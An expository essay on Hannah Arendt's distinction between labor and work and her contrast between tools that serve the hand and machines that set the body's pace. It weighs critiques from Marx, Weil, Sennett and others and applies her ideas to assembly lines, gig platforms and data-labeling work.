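# Hannah Arendt on tools, machines and automation as conditions of human life

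## Labor, work and the idea that humans are conditioned beings

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-born political thinker who came to the United States in 1941 and published nearly all her books in both English and German. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she distinguishes between labor, work and action, which she thinks earlier theorists had conflated, and describes how labor came to dominate modern life. Several sections of the book discuss tools, machines and automation, and include her claim that a tool serves the hand while a machine sets the body's pace. These sections rely on two ideas from earlier in the book, that labor and work are different activities and that the things people make become conditions of their makers' lives.

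*The Human Condition* grew out of a project on Marx. *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Arendt's study of Nazi and Stalinist rule, had dealt at length with the antecedents of Nazi racism but left out the Marxist background to Stalin's terror. She meant to fill the gap with a study called "Totalitarian Elements in Marxism", which she never finished. According to Margaret Canovan's introduction to the 1998 edition of *The Human Condition*, the project led to the lectures Arendt gave at the University of Chicago in April 1956, and these led to the book. A critical edition, *The Modern Challenge to Tradition*, now prints the surviving drafts on Marx. Schmidt (2020), who describes the edition in *De-Centering Arendt*, finds that Arendt was already worried about automation in these writings of the early 1950s, because a society that values people for their productivity cannot simply give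 up wage labor.

*The Archimedean point* (Yaqoob, 2014) explains how Arendt's study of Marx turned into a book with so much about technology in it. Arendt held that totalitarian movements saw people as carriers of a law of nature or of history, and tore down the objects, laws and institutions that stand between people and nature. She looked for the roots of Stalinism and found in Marx a picture of man as a laboring animal, combined with a craftsman's confidence that one can make history as one makes a thing. By 1954 she was asking what would happen to this animal once it had freed itself from labor. Automation made the question practical, because people whose only standing came from their jobs might come to be seen as superfluous and turn to totalitarian movements. Yaqoob finds her reading of Marx questionable, especially the way she divides him into a theorist of labor and a theorist of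 work. He may well be right, but the distinction between labor and work can be useful even if Marx never confused the two.

Arendt finished the book within months of the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested hydrogen bombs, and people were publicly debating automation. Kennerly (2026) recounts in *Automated Athens* how optimists in that debate appealed to ancient Athens. They said automatic machines would replace the craftsmen, enslaved people and subordinated women whose toil had left Athenian citizens free. Arendt also drew on Athens constantly, but she did not share their optimism.

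### Bread and a table

Arendt uses "labor" to mean the activity that keeps a body alive. Someone bakes a loaf of bread, people eat it within a day or so, and the strength they get from it goes into producing the next loaf. Because one has to eat in order to labor and labor in order to eat (p. 143 of the 1998 edition), laboring has no beginning or end of its own and stops only when the laborer dies. Labor also includes the daily chores that keep a house from falling into dirt and decay. Arendt contrasts these chores with Hercules' cleaning of the Augean stables, which he had to do only once, and remarks that a stable stays clean like that only in myth.

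Work is the making of durable things. A carpenter begins with an image of a table, takes wood from a felled tree, and stops when the table is finished. The table may outlast several generations of owners. Action, the third activity, is what people do directly with one another when they speak and begin something new. Arendt regards it as the substance of politics.

Arendt distinguishes labor from work by where the product belongs, what it is for and how long it lasts. A baker could fairly object that baking, like work, has a plan, a start and a finish. Arendt partly concedes this. She writes that if one ignores what becomes of the product, the distinction between labor and work shrinks to a difference of degree, and she finds the contrast between a loaf and a table much more obvious than that between a baker and a carpenter (p. 94).

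She tries the test on two difficult cases, clothes and farmland (p. 138). Clothes wear out as people wear them, but she denies that this makes use a slow kind of consumption, because even flimsy shoes do not spoil if they stay in the cupboard. Wearing shoes happens to destroy them, whereas eating bread consists in destroying it. Farmland is harder because generations of tilling turn wilderness into fields that look like a lasting product of labor. Arendt answers that a field reverts unless somebody tills it again every year, while a finished table needs only ordinary care. This second reply is weaker, since ordinary care is itself a matter of degree, and the cleaning and mending that preserve a table are labor by her own account. The distinction holds well in extreme cases but is unclear for those in between.

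Smith, in *Arendt's Anti-Humanism of Labour*, points out that Arendt uses several criteria at once to distinguish labor from work. One is whether the product is consumable or durable. Another is whether the activity meets the need to stay alive or the need to build a lasting world. A third is location, since labor belongs to private or "social" life, away from the public realm of politics. These criteria agree for bread and for a hand-made table, but they conflict in a furniture factory. A worker who fixes the same leg to every table on the line, for wages spent on food, helps to produce a durable object by repeating a motion that has no end point. Arendt says that most work in the modern world is "performed in the mode of labor" (p. 141). Citing the French sociologist Georges Friedmann, she adds that workers in large factories often do not know the name or exact function of the piece their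 machine produces. Her account of machines is largely about people in this mixed position.

Friedmann drew a different lesson from such factories. He advocated a "humanism of labor", a program for making industrial tasks more varied and giving workers more say in them. He reasoned that a whole person, with convictions and attachments, performs even the simplest operation. Arendt read through the French literature on labor in Paris in 1952, and Smith reports that it exasperated her; she called a humanism of labor "a contradiction in terms". She could have accepted that a whole person stands at the assembly line and still objected that Friedmann and others sought in labor a fulfilment that, in her view, it cannot give, however well managers arrange it.

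### Two sides of one person, and the world between people

Arendt calls the human being who labors *animal laborans* and the human being who makes things *homo faber*. Both terms describe every person, not separate classes of people. A carpenter, for example, is *homo faber* when he makes a table. Nothing about the finished table requires a second one, but he makes another because he has to eat, and at that point, she says, "his working coincides with his laboring" (p. 143). He is then *animal laborans* as well.

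Arendt's "society of laborers" is one whose members regard whatever they do as a way of keeping life going. They need not be laborers themselves (p. 46), and in her view even presidents and kings had come to think of their offices as jobs that the life of society required.

Arendt uses "the world", or "the human artifice", to mean what *homo faber* builds up over time. It includes tables, houses, streets and tools, and Yaqoob also counts laws and institutions. Arendt distinguishes the world from nature and from the planet, which she calls "earth". The things that make up the world usually exist before a person is born and remain after that person dies. Bread belongs to it only briefly, because it is eaten soon after it is baked. Her favorite image for the world is a table, which both joins and separates the people seated around it (p. 52).

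Arendt thinks durable things are not only convenient but also give human life a stable setting. She describes nature as moving in circles, with one generation of animals replacing another without anything she would call a biography. A human life can run in a line from birth to death, and somebody can tell it as a story, because it takes place among things that last long enough for a person to arrive among them and leave them (p. 97). If people began to use up tables and houses the way they use up bread, they would lose that setting.

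### How made things condition their makers

The conditions Arendt describes in *The Human Condition* include what people find already there: the earth, birth and death, the body's needs, and the fact that there are many people, no two the same. On p. 9 she adds the things people make, which become conditions of human existence once people have lived with them for some time and have to reckon with them. These self-made conditions, she writes, "possess the same conditioning power as natural things". She therefore describes humans as beings who are always conditioned, whatever they do.

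When a household acquires a large table, the family starts to eat at fixed places and at a fixed height, children learn to sit still at it, and the next house needs a room that will hold it. The table shapes the household's habits even though somebody made it and could have made it differently, or not at all. Similarly, a town has to build bridges over a canal just as it would over a natural river. Arendt argues that human existence would be impossible without things, and that things would be a mere heap of unrelated articles if they conditioned nobody.

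Arendt gives no evidence for these claims, and her wording is inconsistent. In one sentence, everything people come in contact with immediately becomes a condition of their existence. A few lines later, she speaks of whatever "touches or enters into a sustained relationship with human life". The first wording makes even a pebble underfoot a condition, which makes the thesis nearly trivial. Her later argument needs the second wording, which also fits the example of the table. She offers no way to compare how strongly two things condition people, so "the same power" is best read as meaning that made things shape lives in the same way as rivers and winters, not necessarily to the same degree. One has to find out case by case how much a particular thing, such as a hammer or a conveyor belt, shapes lives.

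Arendt also holds that these conditions do not fully determine human beings. She writes that the conditions of human existence "never condition us absolutely" (p. 11), and her example is modern science. Everyone on earth sees the sun cross the sky, and in the sixteenth century nobody could leave the ground to check whether it really moved. Copernicus nevertheless reasoned as if from a point away from the earth and concluded that the earth goes around the sun, so living on the earth did not limit his thinking to what he could see from it.

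For the same reason, Arendt refuses to treat the human condition as a human nature. She imagines people who have emigrated to another planet and live under conditions mostly of their own making (p. 10). Labor, work, action and even thought as we know them would no longer make sense there, she supposes, yet the emigrants would still be human, and all one could say about their "nature" is that they were still conditioned beings. Ashcroft (2024), in *Technology, Modernity, and the Possibility of Historical Understanding*, connects this doubt about human nature with Arendt's interest in technology. If people's behavior does not come from a fixed essence, one has to look at how the world conditions them, and technology was changing that world. On Arendt's terms, critics also cannot object that a machine violates human nature. They have to say what kind of condition it becomes for the people who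 live with it and why that condition is bad, which is part of the reason she has so little patience with the usual dispute over whether people should adapt to machines or machines to people.

### The Prologue's warning

Arendt writes in the Prologue (pp. 4–5) that automation will probably empty the factories within a few decades and free mankind from the burden of laboring. But the society it frees, she argues, has come to think of every activity as making a living and no longer knows the higher activities that would make this freedom worth having. She sees the prospect of "a society of laborers without labor" and writes that surely nothing could be worse.

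Arendt points out that freedom from labor was not new, since a privileged few had always had it. The Athenian citizen whom the optimists admired left the household to his slaves and took part in politics, whereas Arendt expects the modern laborer mainly to shop. A recent article, *Rethinking Automation and the Future of Work with Hannah Arendt*, takes up this concern and adds over-consumption to the list of problems that automation may cause. Arendt's warning does not depend on when automation empties the factories, but it does depend on her bleak estimate of what people would do with free time, which the Prologue asserts without support.

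Having said that nothing could be worse, Arendt declines to say what anyone should do about it. She writes that answers to such problems are "matters of practical politics, subject to the agreement of many" (p. 5), and that one person's theory cannot supply them as though there were only one solution. She herself proposes "nothing more than to think what we are doing". Her refusal to prescribe follows from her own distinctions. Canovan stresses how dangerous Arendt thought it to treat politics as a kind of making, in which a planner imposes a model on people as a carpenter imposes one on wood. A thinker who drew up the right design for an automated society and handed it over for execution would be treating politics this way.

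## How tools serve the maker and machines pace the laborer

Arendt's contrast between tools and machines comes at the end of an argument about means and ends in §20 of *The Human Condition* (pp. 144–147). She starts with the maker. A joiner who wants a table needs flat boards and tight joints, so he picks up a plane and a saw. The table he has in mind also determines how many helpers he needs and what they do first. Arendt writes that the end product "produces and organizes" the means (p. 153). While the work lasts, the joiner judges every tool by whether it suits the table.

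By contrast, people labor to eat and eat to labor, so either activity could count as the means to the other. Arendt concludes that the distinction between means and ends "simply does not make sense" here (p. 145), and that tools stop being instruments in the full sense once a laborer uses them. The rhythm of the motion governs what the laborer does more than any purpose or product, taking the role that the finished product had for the maker. Labor goes best when the movements are regular, and several people hauling on a rope have to pull in time with one another. Body and tool come to "swing in the same repetitive movement" (p. 146).

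The body drives the movement of a hand tool, but a machine's movement "enforces the movements of the body" (p. 146). Arendt thinks this reversal came easily, since laboring was repetitive and half automatic long before anyone mechanized it. In her account, even the most refined tool remains a servant that can neither guide nor replace the hand, while even the most primitive machine guides the body's labor and eventually replaces it (p. 147). Readers often overlook her qualification that people as such do not become the servants of their machines; the mechanical process replaces the body's rhythm only "as long as the work at the machines lasts" (p. 147).

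The weakest step in Arendt's argument is the one from consumption to the loss of the distinction between means and ends. A woman digging potatoes knows what the spade is for, and she fetches a fork if the soil is heavy, even if life as a whole runs in a circle. Arendt herself grants that labor produces "for the end of consumption" (p. 143). The point about rhythm does not depend on this step, since rowers crossing a lake have a clear end, reaching the far shore, and still have to row in time with one another.

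### A plane, an oar, a drill and a sewing machine

The hand plane fits Arendt's description of a tool best. The joiner decides when each stroke begins, and if the blade tears the grain, he stops and turns the board around. Daniel Bell's *Work and Its Discontents* (1956), which Arendt cites, quotes the philosopher John Dewey's similar point that people learn from handling a tool but learn nothing from regulating a machine. Still, the plane guides the hand a little. Its flat sole holds the blade at a fixed depth, so a beginner gets a smoother board with a plane than with a chisel. Arendt's statement is too strong unless she means only that no tool sets the timing of the hand's movements.

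An oar has no motor and is a tool by Arendt's wording on p. 147, but a galley rower is in just the position she ascribes to the laborer at a machine. He has less say over his pace than most machine operators do, because an officer calls the stroke and a man who misses it fouls the oars around him. Arendt's remark that people who labor in a gang need a common rhythm explains the rower's position. His rhythm comes from the officer and the other rowers.

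Carrigan's blog post *Hannah Arendt on machinic rhythms and their power to consume our autonomy* gives a milder case, quoting the mowing scene from *Anna Karenina*. The landowner Levin mows until the scythe seems to swing his body, and these are his happiest moments. Carrigan suspects that Arendt would answer by distinguishing tools from machines, and wonders whether a machine could ever give anyone this feeling. But Levin's experience is already a problem for the claim that a tool always remains the hand's servant, and it better fits the description of body and implement swinging together.

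The power drill is hard to classify as either a tool or a machine. Electricity turns the bit, and Arendt describes the machines of the industrial revolution as putting "the superior power of natural forces" in place of human labor power (p. 147). By that test a drill is a machine. But its user squeezes a trigger, holds the bit where he wants the hole and lets go when the hole is deep enough. Arendt does not separate the source of the power from what sets the pace. The engine in a cotton mill supplied the power and also set the pace, but a small electric motor with a switch supplies power while leaving the pace to the user.

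Someone making a single dress for a child at home can stitch far faster with a sewing machine than by hand, and she controls the speed with a pedal. In a clothing factory, an operator may use much the same model to sew the same pocket onto hundreds of pairs of trousers. She also has a pedal, but she hurries because she is paid by the piece, bundles arrive from the operator before her, and another operator is waiting for her work. "Tool" and "machine" therefore work better as names for two relations between a person and an implement than for two kinds of hardware. On this reading, Arendt has to give up her claim that even the most primitive machine guides the body's labor, but she can still describe what changes for someone who has to keep up with a machine.

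### The division of labor, and necessity out of sight

Arendt comes close to this conclusion herself in §16, where she distinguishes specialization from the division of labor. Specialization brings together the different skills a product requires, as a house requires a mason, a carpenter and a glazier. The division of labor breaks one task into motions so simple that anybody can perform any of them, and then adds up the efforts of interchangeable people. She holds that the division of labor, "rather than increased mechanization" (p. 125), displaced the specialized crafts. Later she cites Adam Smith's pin-makers, each of whom performed one small operation, as evidence that the division of labor came before machine work and supplied its principle (p. 161).

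Divided labor can impose a pace even without machinery, as Bell shows with an example from Marx. In type-making, one founder could cast 2,000 pieces of type in an hour, a breaker could break up 4,000 and a polisher could finish 8,000. To keep one polisher busy, the workshop needed two breakers and four founders. If a founder slowed down, the workers after him ran short of type. The employer also had to hire and dismiss workers in multiples of seven.

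Tools and machines make labor easier without changing its nature. They multiply human strength, but the needs that make people labor keep returning, and Arendt says that implements "only serve to hide" this necessity from the senses (p. 125). A washing machine saves hours of scrubbing, but the clothes get dirty again and somebody has to load it next week. She thinks this hiding is dangerous because people win freedom by struggling against necessity, and they will hardly struggle against what they no longer notice (p. 121). In a slave society, the sight of the slaves kept necessity in plain view. She also doubts that appliances can take over the whole burden, since a hundred kitchen gadgets never fully replace one servant (p. 122). Each gadget does a limited job, whereas a servant attends to whatever the household needs next.

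Arendt offers no evidence for her psychological claim that easier chores make people forget necessity. Even with a washing machine, parents of small children may be quite aware that the laundry never ends.

### What factory workers reported

Arendt offers evidence for the rhythm argument in a long footnote (pp. 145–146). She begins with the economist Karl Bücher's 1897 collection of labor songs. A later study by Joseph Schopp found songs that accompanied labor but none that accompanied craft work, because craftsmen sang together after they had finished. Arendt infers that work has no "natural" rhythm. She also says that laborers complain about the artificial rhythm of machines less often than their sympathizers do, and seem to get as much pleasure from repetitive machine work as from other repetitive labor. Bücher had written that monotonous tasks exhaust people only when they cannot be given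 a rhythm.

Arendt then casts doubt on all of this. She reports that workers themselves give a different reason for preferring repetitive tasks, which is that they can think about something else. Berlin workers called this *geistig wegtreten*, roughly "to step away in one's mind". According to an investigation by a Max Planck institute, about 90 per cent of workers preferred monotonous tasks. Arendt compares this reason with the early Christian advice that manual labor suits monks because it leaves the mind free for contemplation.

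Arendt took the figure secondhand from a 1954 book by Thielicke and Pentzlin, and she does not say how many workers the institute asked or what alternative it offered them. The figure also fits poorly with her main text. If workers like the job because it leaves their minds free, then they are not drawn to its rhythm, and a laborer whose thoughts are elsewhere can hardly have lost track of the difference between himself and his implement.

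Two works that Arendt cites elsewhere in the book suggest otherwise. The philosopher Simone Weil worked in three factories in and around Paris between December 1934 and August 1935, and her factory diary appeared in *La condition ouvrière* (1951). Arendt calls it the only book in the huge literature on labor that is free of prejudice and sentimentality (p. 131). Weil found that to meet the piece rates she had to repeat her movements faster than she could think, which ruled out daydreaming as well as reflection. She wrote that the great temptation was to stop thinking altogether, because then it hurt less. In an essay in the same volume, she denied that machine operators have a rhythm. A good mower or runner makes tiny pauses that give even fast movement an unhurried look, whereas the operator has only a cadence, in which each motion follows the last without a pause. If she is right, machines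 destroy the natural rhythm of labor, whereas Arendt supposes that they speed it up.

Weil's account rests on the experience of one person, who was in poor health and new to the job. For *The Man on the Assembly Line* (1952), Charles Walker and Robert Guest interviewed 180 workers from a General Motors assembly plant in their homes. The workers liked the pay, but most disliked the mechanical pace and the repetition. One man said the whole plant cheered when the line broke down. About a third of those who performed a single operation called their job very or fairly interesting, compared with more than two thirds of those who performed five or more. Walker and Guest also listed "surface mental attention" among the characteristics of mass production. They meant that the work gives workers nothing to think about but needs such constant watching that their minds can't wander.

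According to *Quality on the Line*, a paper on the Yale Technology Project, the interviews were part of a series of studies that Walker's team carried out in two General Motors plants between 1946 and 1959, partly to find remedies for the high levels of dissatisfaction it found there. In Britain, a Cambridge team interviewed assemblers in six departments of a car plant in Luton. As McLennan reports in *Vauxhall Motors Limited*, their jobs were short, repetitive and undemanding, and the assembly line controlled the rhythm and speed of the work.

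Some of this is compatible with the 90 per cent, because a job can be monotonous without being machine-paced. A person who folds boxes at her own speed may well be glad to think about the weekend. The assembly line takes away control over speed, and the car workers objected to that loss. Their testimony supports Arendt's description of what a machine does to the body's movements, but not her suggestion that laborers find the machine's rhythm about as agreeable as any other.

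### Who sets the speed

Marx described the same reversal ninety years earlier, in the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He writes that in handicraft the worker uses a tool, while in the factory "the machine makes use of him." He also defines a machine more sharply than Arendt does, as a mechanism that takes over the tool from the worker's hand and performs the operations the worker used to perform with it. The source of power doesn't matter, since otherwise an ox-drawn plough would be a machine and a fast loom that one person turns by hand would be a tool. By this definition, a power drill is still a tool, and a sewing machine is a machine even at home.

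Marx attributes the worker's subordination to capital. He argues that wherever production serves to enlarge somebody's capital, the means of production employ the worker rather than the other way around, and machinery only gives this inversion a tangible, technical form. He blames the long hours and intense pace on the way capitalists use machines, which in other hands could shorten the working day. Arendt emphasizes laboring itself, which is repetitive whoever owns the equipment, so a change of owner would not change the laborer's movements.

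Bell supplies evidence for both. In 1949 workers at Ford's River Rouge plant walked out over the speed of the assembly lines. The company admitted that at certain times of day it ran them faster than the agreed rate, by up to 5 per cent on six lines there and by 10 per cent at its Lincoln plant. The nature of laboring did not require the extra speed. Frederick Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", raised one laborer's output from 12½ to 47 tons of pig iron a day without a machine, by prescribing details such as how far the man walked and when he rested. The machine operators whom the sociologist Donald Roy studied still had some control over their time, because they raced through their piecework quota in four or five hours so that they could idle for the rest of the shift.

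In Arendt's favor, Bell quotes Lenin urging Soviet Russia to study, teach and adopt the Taylor system. Within a few years of the revolution that removed the capitalists, managers were again timing workers with stopwatches. A Marxist can fairly reply that Soviet workers never controlled their factories and had only exchanged one master for another, but this moves the argument from ownership to control. A woman who sewed at home for a contractor might own her sewing machine and still have to work at a rushed pace to earn enough.

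If the members of a bakery cooperative own a conveyor oven and vote on its speed, they can choose a humane one, which the Ford workers could not. During the shift, they still have to load the trays when the belt arrives. Control over the speed explains most of what workers have fought about, and on that Marx is a better guide than Arendt. Arendt is right that workers must still adjust to the machine after the vote, but the cause is the belt, not the labor itself. A peasant with a hoe is laboring in Arendt's fullest sense, yet his tool doesn't determine when he bends down.

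### Sennett's objection

Richard Sennett, a sociologist and former student of Arendt's, criticizes her division between *animal laborans* and *homo faber* in *The Craftsman* (2008). As he reads her, *animal laborans* asks only how to do a thing, while *homo faber* asks why, and thinking begins once the labor is done. Sennett thinks this slights people who work with their hands. He argues that "thinking and feeling are contained within the process of making", since a craftsman discovers problems in the material, changes the plan and develops judgment through years of repetition.

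Arendt could answer that most of Sennett's people, such as potters, violin makers and programmers, make lasting things and so belong to *homo faber* by her own definition. She could add that she never denies that laborers think, since the workers in her footnote think a good deal, though about something other than the task. Her distinction concerns what controls the movement of the hands, and on an assembly line even a worker's best idea about the job has no effect on when the next car arrives.

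This reply supports her account of the assembly line, but it does not cover everything she calls labor. A cook who tastes a sauce, finds it flat and adds lemon is using means to an end, with attention and skill, though the sauce will be gone within the hour. Arendt could say that the cook is *homo faber* while adjusting the sauce, since *homo faber* and *animal laborans* describe sides of one person. But then we can no longer infer from a product's short life how people produce it. Sennett's objection also applies to her account of work, in which the maker starts with an image of the product and follows it throughout (pp. 140–141), because many makers find out what they are making as they go.

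### Software that sets the pace

Charlton (2025), in *Arendt among the machines*, applies the distinction between labor and work to digital platforms. His first case is Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The platform ranks freelancers, allocates tasks by algorithm, handles payments, settles disputes and monitors compliance with software that takes screenshots, although it advertises independence and a freelancer who designs a logo for a client at first resembles *homo faber*. Charlton studied what Upwork users wrote in Reddit support communities between 2012 and 2020. They described unpaid or underpaid effort to win good ratings and satisfy the algorithm, and they complained that the platform set prices and removed people for reasons they could not see. They shared membership of the platform, whatever their craft. Charlton concludes that "gig labour" would be a more accurate name than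 "gig work".

His second case is the click work behind AI, in which people label images and other training data. Visiting a "click factory" in Nairobi in 2019, he was struck by how little the workers' repetitive tasks had to do with any end they could recognize. He compares them to Arendt's factory laborers, who adjust the rhythm of their bodies to the movement of a machine. He thinks platforms have spread labor around the world at a time when people expected automation to abolish it.

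The evidence for Upwork is limited because people who write in a support forum are likely to have complaints. It does show that freelancers depend on a company they cannot bargain with. It is less clear whether this makes their activity labor in Arendt's sense. A freelance programmer may still start from a plan, finish a durable product and hand it over. Depending on Upwork's ratings is more like a craftsman's dependence on a powerful merchant than like standing at a conveyor belt. The click workers are a stronger case of labor, because the division of labor has split their work into tasks so small that they see no product.

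Software can be a machine in Arendt's sense, even without moving parts, if it sets the timing of a person's movements during the task. A program that directs a warehouse worker to a shelf and counts down the seconds sets her pace as an assembly line does. So does a labeling program that shows a new image every four seconds, but not one that waits for the worker to click "next", although low pay per image may hurry her just as much, as it hurried the woman sewing at home. Upwork's rankings and screenshots put pressure on people over days and weeks but let them choose when to type the next key, so they are closer to a foreman or a market than to a machine.

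Carrigan would extend the idea to social media, but admits that it is harder to see body and tool moving in the same rhythm there. People join a platform to share their thoughts, and after a while they start looking for thoughts to post, which is a good example of a means turning into an end. But they can put the phone down in the middle of a sentence, while a worker on an assembly line can't stop partway through a task.

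## Whether people adapt to machines or machines to people

The workers who walked out at River Rouge wanted Ford to run the line at a speed that suited them. In the 1950s, engineers, trade unionists and politicians argued about the same issue in much more general terms, as a question of "man" and "the machine". The debate had started in the United States, and *Die Ersetzung des Menschen?* ("The Replacement of Man?"; Hessler, 2015) describes its West German side. By 1957 one contributor was already describing a deluge of literature on automation. Siegfried Balke, the minister for atomic affairs, called people's position in the work process one of the hardest questions automation raised. At a large union conference in 1963, there was a call for lawyers, doctors, sociologists and others to find people a place in an almost perfect technical world where they could remain human, even at work.

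Much of the alarm was about the computer, which people then called the "electronic brain". Descartes had compared the human body to a machine but held that the mind set people apart, and now machines seemed to be taking over mental tasks too. The Association of German Engineers replied in its journal that man would remain the master of technology. Hessler thinks the engineers said so partly to make automation acceptable.

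On p. 147 of *The Human Condition*, Arendt calls the discussion of whether to adjust man to the machine or the machine to man's "nature" apparently endless and says it must be sterile.

### Why Arendt calls the debate sterile

Arendt starts from the thesis that humans are conditioned beings, and adds that machines are now as inescapable a condition as tools were in earlier ages. She concludes that man "adjusted" himself to an environment of machines "the moment he designed them", so the question of whether people ought to adjust is about something that has already happened. She also rejects the opposite proposal, to fit machines to human nature, because of her doubts about human nature.

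Arendt's claim that man adjusted to machines "the moment he designed them" is too strong. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, but nobody built it in his lifetime, and the design changed hardly anyone's life. Her more careful wording requires lasting contact with machines, which means that adjustment takes years and that for a while people can still decide whether they want the machine. Her conclusion fits the power loom and the car better than a newly proposed machine.

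Arendt thinks the debate is sterile but finds it revealing that the question arose at all. Nobody had ever wondered whether man was adjusted to his tools, and "one might as well have adjusted him to his hands" (p. 147). Machines differ, she argues, because they impose a rhythm on the body, while a tool remains under the hand's control.

Arendt understates how much people must adapt to tools. An apprentice needs years to get used to a set of chisels, and a child learning the violin has to turn her left arm in a way that nothing else in her life requires. People have also long fitted tools to their users, for example by making small violins for children. But however much she practices, a worker at a machine can't choose when to move as a violinist can with a bow, and this gave people a reason to ask whether people were adapting to machines or machines to people.

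### Slowing down an assembly line

Arendt says that people adjusted to machines as soon as they designed them, and a few lines later that machines demand an adjustment that tools never did. These claims seem to conflict, but they are consistent if "adjust" has two meanings. In one sense, people adjust to machines by living among them, as they live among roads and rivers. This applies to everyone, including those who never touch a machine at work. In the other sense, a person adjusts to a machine by matching her movements to it during a task, and this stops when the shift ends.

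Suppose a car plant runs its line at 60 cars an hour, giving each worker one minute per car. Many workers cannot keep up, so the managers slow the line to 50 cars an hour, or 72 seconds per car. In the ordinary sense, the managers have adjusted the machine to the people. The workers are less hurried and probably make fewer mistakes, but they still have to match their movements to the line, because the next car arrives after 72 seconds whether or not they are ready. Life in the town also stays much the same. Buses still run to fit the shifts, families eat when the day shift comes home, and most people drive to the shops.

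The managers could go further and let each worker send the car on when she has finished. She would no longer have to keep pace with the line, though she would still live in a town that depends on cars. Volvo did something like this at its plant in Uddevalla, Sweden, where around 1990 small teams assembled whole cars at fixed stations.

These choices are the basis of the strongest objection to Arendt's argument. The thesis that people are conditioned beings applies equally to every machine, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. A family will get used to almost any house, but the architect's choice between steps and a ramp at the front door still matters a great deal to a grandmother in a wheelchair. Likewise, people will have to live with some kind of factory, but which kind is still worth debating. This debate does not require a theory of human nature. To set the height of a workbench,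 an engineer needs to know how tall the workers are and whether their backs hurt.

Arendt supplies a standard for such decisions. On the page where she dismisses the debate, she writes that machines make the laborer adjust "the natural rhythm of his body" to their movement. If bodies have a natural rhythm, a machine can suit it more or less well. Her best reply would be that she never meant to rule out arguments about benches and line speeds, which belong to the practical politics that the Prologue leaves to the agreement of many people. That reply is sensible, but she does not make it on p. 147. Her argument works against the general question of whether mankind should adjust to machinery, but it has little force against a union that wants a slower line.

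### Whether Arendt was a technological determinist

Charlton argues that Arendt was not a "strict technological determinist", although her claim about adjustment can make her sound like one. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and dictates the shape of society. On Charlton's reading, Arendt gave technology a structural role, in that the design of a workplace builds in relations of power, so that a factory favors labor and a workshop favors work. But it is always people who act, he argues, even when they act against themselves.

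This fits her claim that the conditions of human life never condition people absolutely. Charlton is less faithful to her text when he describes technology as a tool of domination that unscrupulous people or movements use for their own gain. No such people appear in her account of machines, where a conveyor belt sets the pace even if everyone involved means well. He also says she warns that machines may take over "monitoring and control" of humans. The footnote he draws on (p. 149) cites John Diebold, an American writer on automation, who expected machines to take over the monitoring and control tasks that people were performing in factories. It doesn't concern surveillance of workers, though workers on digital platforms may have good reason to fear that.

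In *Arendt y la tecnología*, García Labrador reads Arendt as ambivalent: she holds that technology is politically neutral, but also foresees that it might alter the human condition until people passively gave themselves up to an endless life process. Technology is neutral in the sense that no machine comes with a political program, but machines affect people before anybody decides what to use them for, since a production line shapes its workers' day whatever it produces. Near the end of *The Human Condition*, Arendt writes that it is "quite conceivable" that the modern age will end in passivity (p. 322), whereas a determinist would have said that it must.

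The passage that most favors a determinist reading comes at the end of §20, where Arendt quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg. He compared technical apparatus to the shell of a turtle and wrote that technology no longer looked like the product of a conscious effort, but more like a biological development of mankind (p. 153). The comparison implies that people have no more choice over their technology than a turtle has over its shell. But Arendt is describing how technology appears from the vantage point of the latest developments, and it would make little sense for her to urge readers to "think what we are doing" if she believed they had no choice in it.

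### Whether machines serve the world

Arendt thinks the important question about machines is whether they "still serve the world and its things" or have begun to rule and even destroy them (p. 151). The German engineers promised that man would be the master of his machines, and their critics feared that he would be the slave. In her view, both sides asked the wrong question because they assumed that every implement is meant to make life easier and labor less painful, and so considered only how machines affect people. She argues that a tool is related much more closely to the object it helps to make.

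A crane that lifts the roof beams of a town hall serves the world in this sense, even if its operator finds the job exhausting, because the hall will stand for generations. A machine that made chairs so flimsy that people threw them away every spring would fail Arendt's test, however pleasant it was to operate.

She supports this with a doubtful historical claim, that the toolmaker invented implements to erect a world and not, or at least not primarily, to help the life process. Many of the oldest stone tools that archaeologists have found were for cutting meat and breaking bones, which served the life process directly. She could answer that a stone knife outlasts the meal, since she observes on p. 144 that implements are the only tangible things that survive both laboring and consuming. That durability makes the knife part of the world, but it does not show that anyone made it in order to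 build a world.

Arendt judges machines by what they do for things rather than by what they do for people, and she gives her reasons in §21. While a carpenter is making a chair, the chair is the end that justifies cutting up the wood. Once finished, it becomes a means to sitting comfortably or earning money, which are useful for something else in turn. If people judged everything by its use, every end would become a means to a further end, and nobody could say what the whole series was for. Arendt quotes the question that the writer Lessing put to the utilitarians of his day: "And what is the use of use?" (p. 154). She says that people do some things "in order to" get something else, and other things "for the sake of" what gives them meaning. A society of craftsmen does everything for the sake of usefulness, which cannot supply meaning because it always refers to something further.

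One can end the series of means and ends by declaring the human user the final end. Arendt objects that the tree and the table then count only as means to the user's purposes. She thinks Plato already saw this danger in his reply to Protagoras, who, she insists, called man the measure of all *use* things, not of all things. If the user is the measure, the wind is only something that warms or refreshes people, and they no longer experience it as a force in its own right (p. 158).

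Arendt sees the same difficulty in Kant, who held that every human being is an end in himself. She acknowledges that Kant wanted to keep people from using one another as means, but he also allowed man, as the supreme end, to subject all of nature to himself if he could (pp. 155–156). Her criticism is fair to Kant but too hard on his formula, because someone can refuse to treat people merely as means and still believe that an old forest deserves protection for its own sake.

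Arendt does not simply side with *homo faber* against *animal laborans*. Only the maker's habit of thinking in means and ends can build a world. But if he keeps thinking this way once the world is built, he treats finished things as material for his next project, and the world becomes as worthless as the wood he started with (p. 156). Arendt accepts using means to achieve ends, but she objects to making usefulness the ultimate standard for life and the world (p. 157).

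Her standard is closer to human benefit than it sounds. She writes that the most important task of the human artifice is to offer mortals "a dwelling place more permanent and more stable than themselves" (p. 152). A dwelling place is good for the people who live in it, so she is in effect asking critics of technology to count a benefit they tend to overlook, having lasting things in common. But this gives her no way to weigh that benefit against others. If the crane injured its operators, she would need another principle to explain why the town should stop using it, and §21 doesn't provide one.

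### Anders on shame

Günther Anders, a philosopher and Arendt's first husband, thought that people had begun to measure themselves against their products. *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) opens with a visit he made to an exhibition of technology in California in 1942. A friend he calls T. fell silent in front of the machines and hid his hands behind his back. Anders called this reaction "Promethean shame". He concluded that T. was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were compared with such perfect machines, and more deeply ashamed of having been born rather than manufactured.

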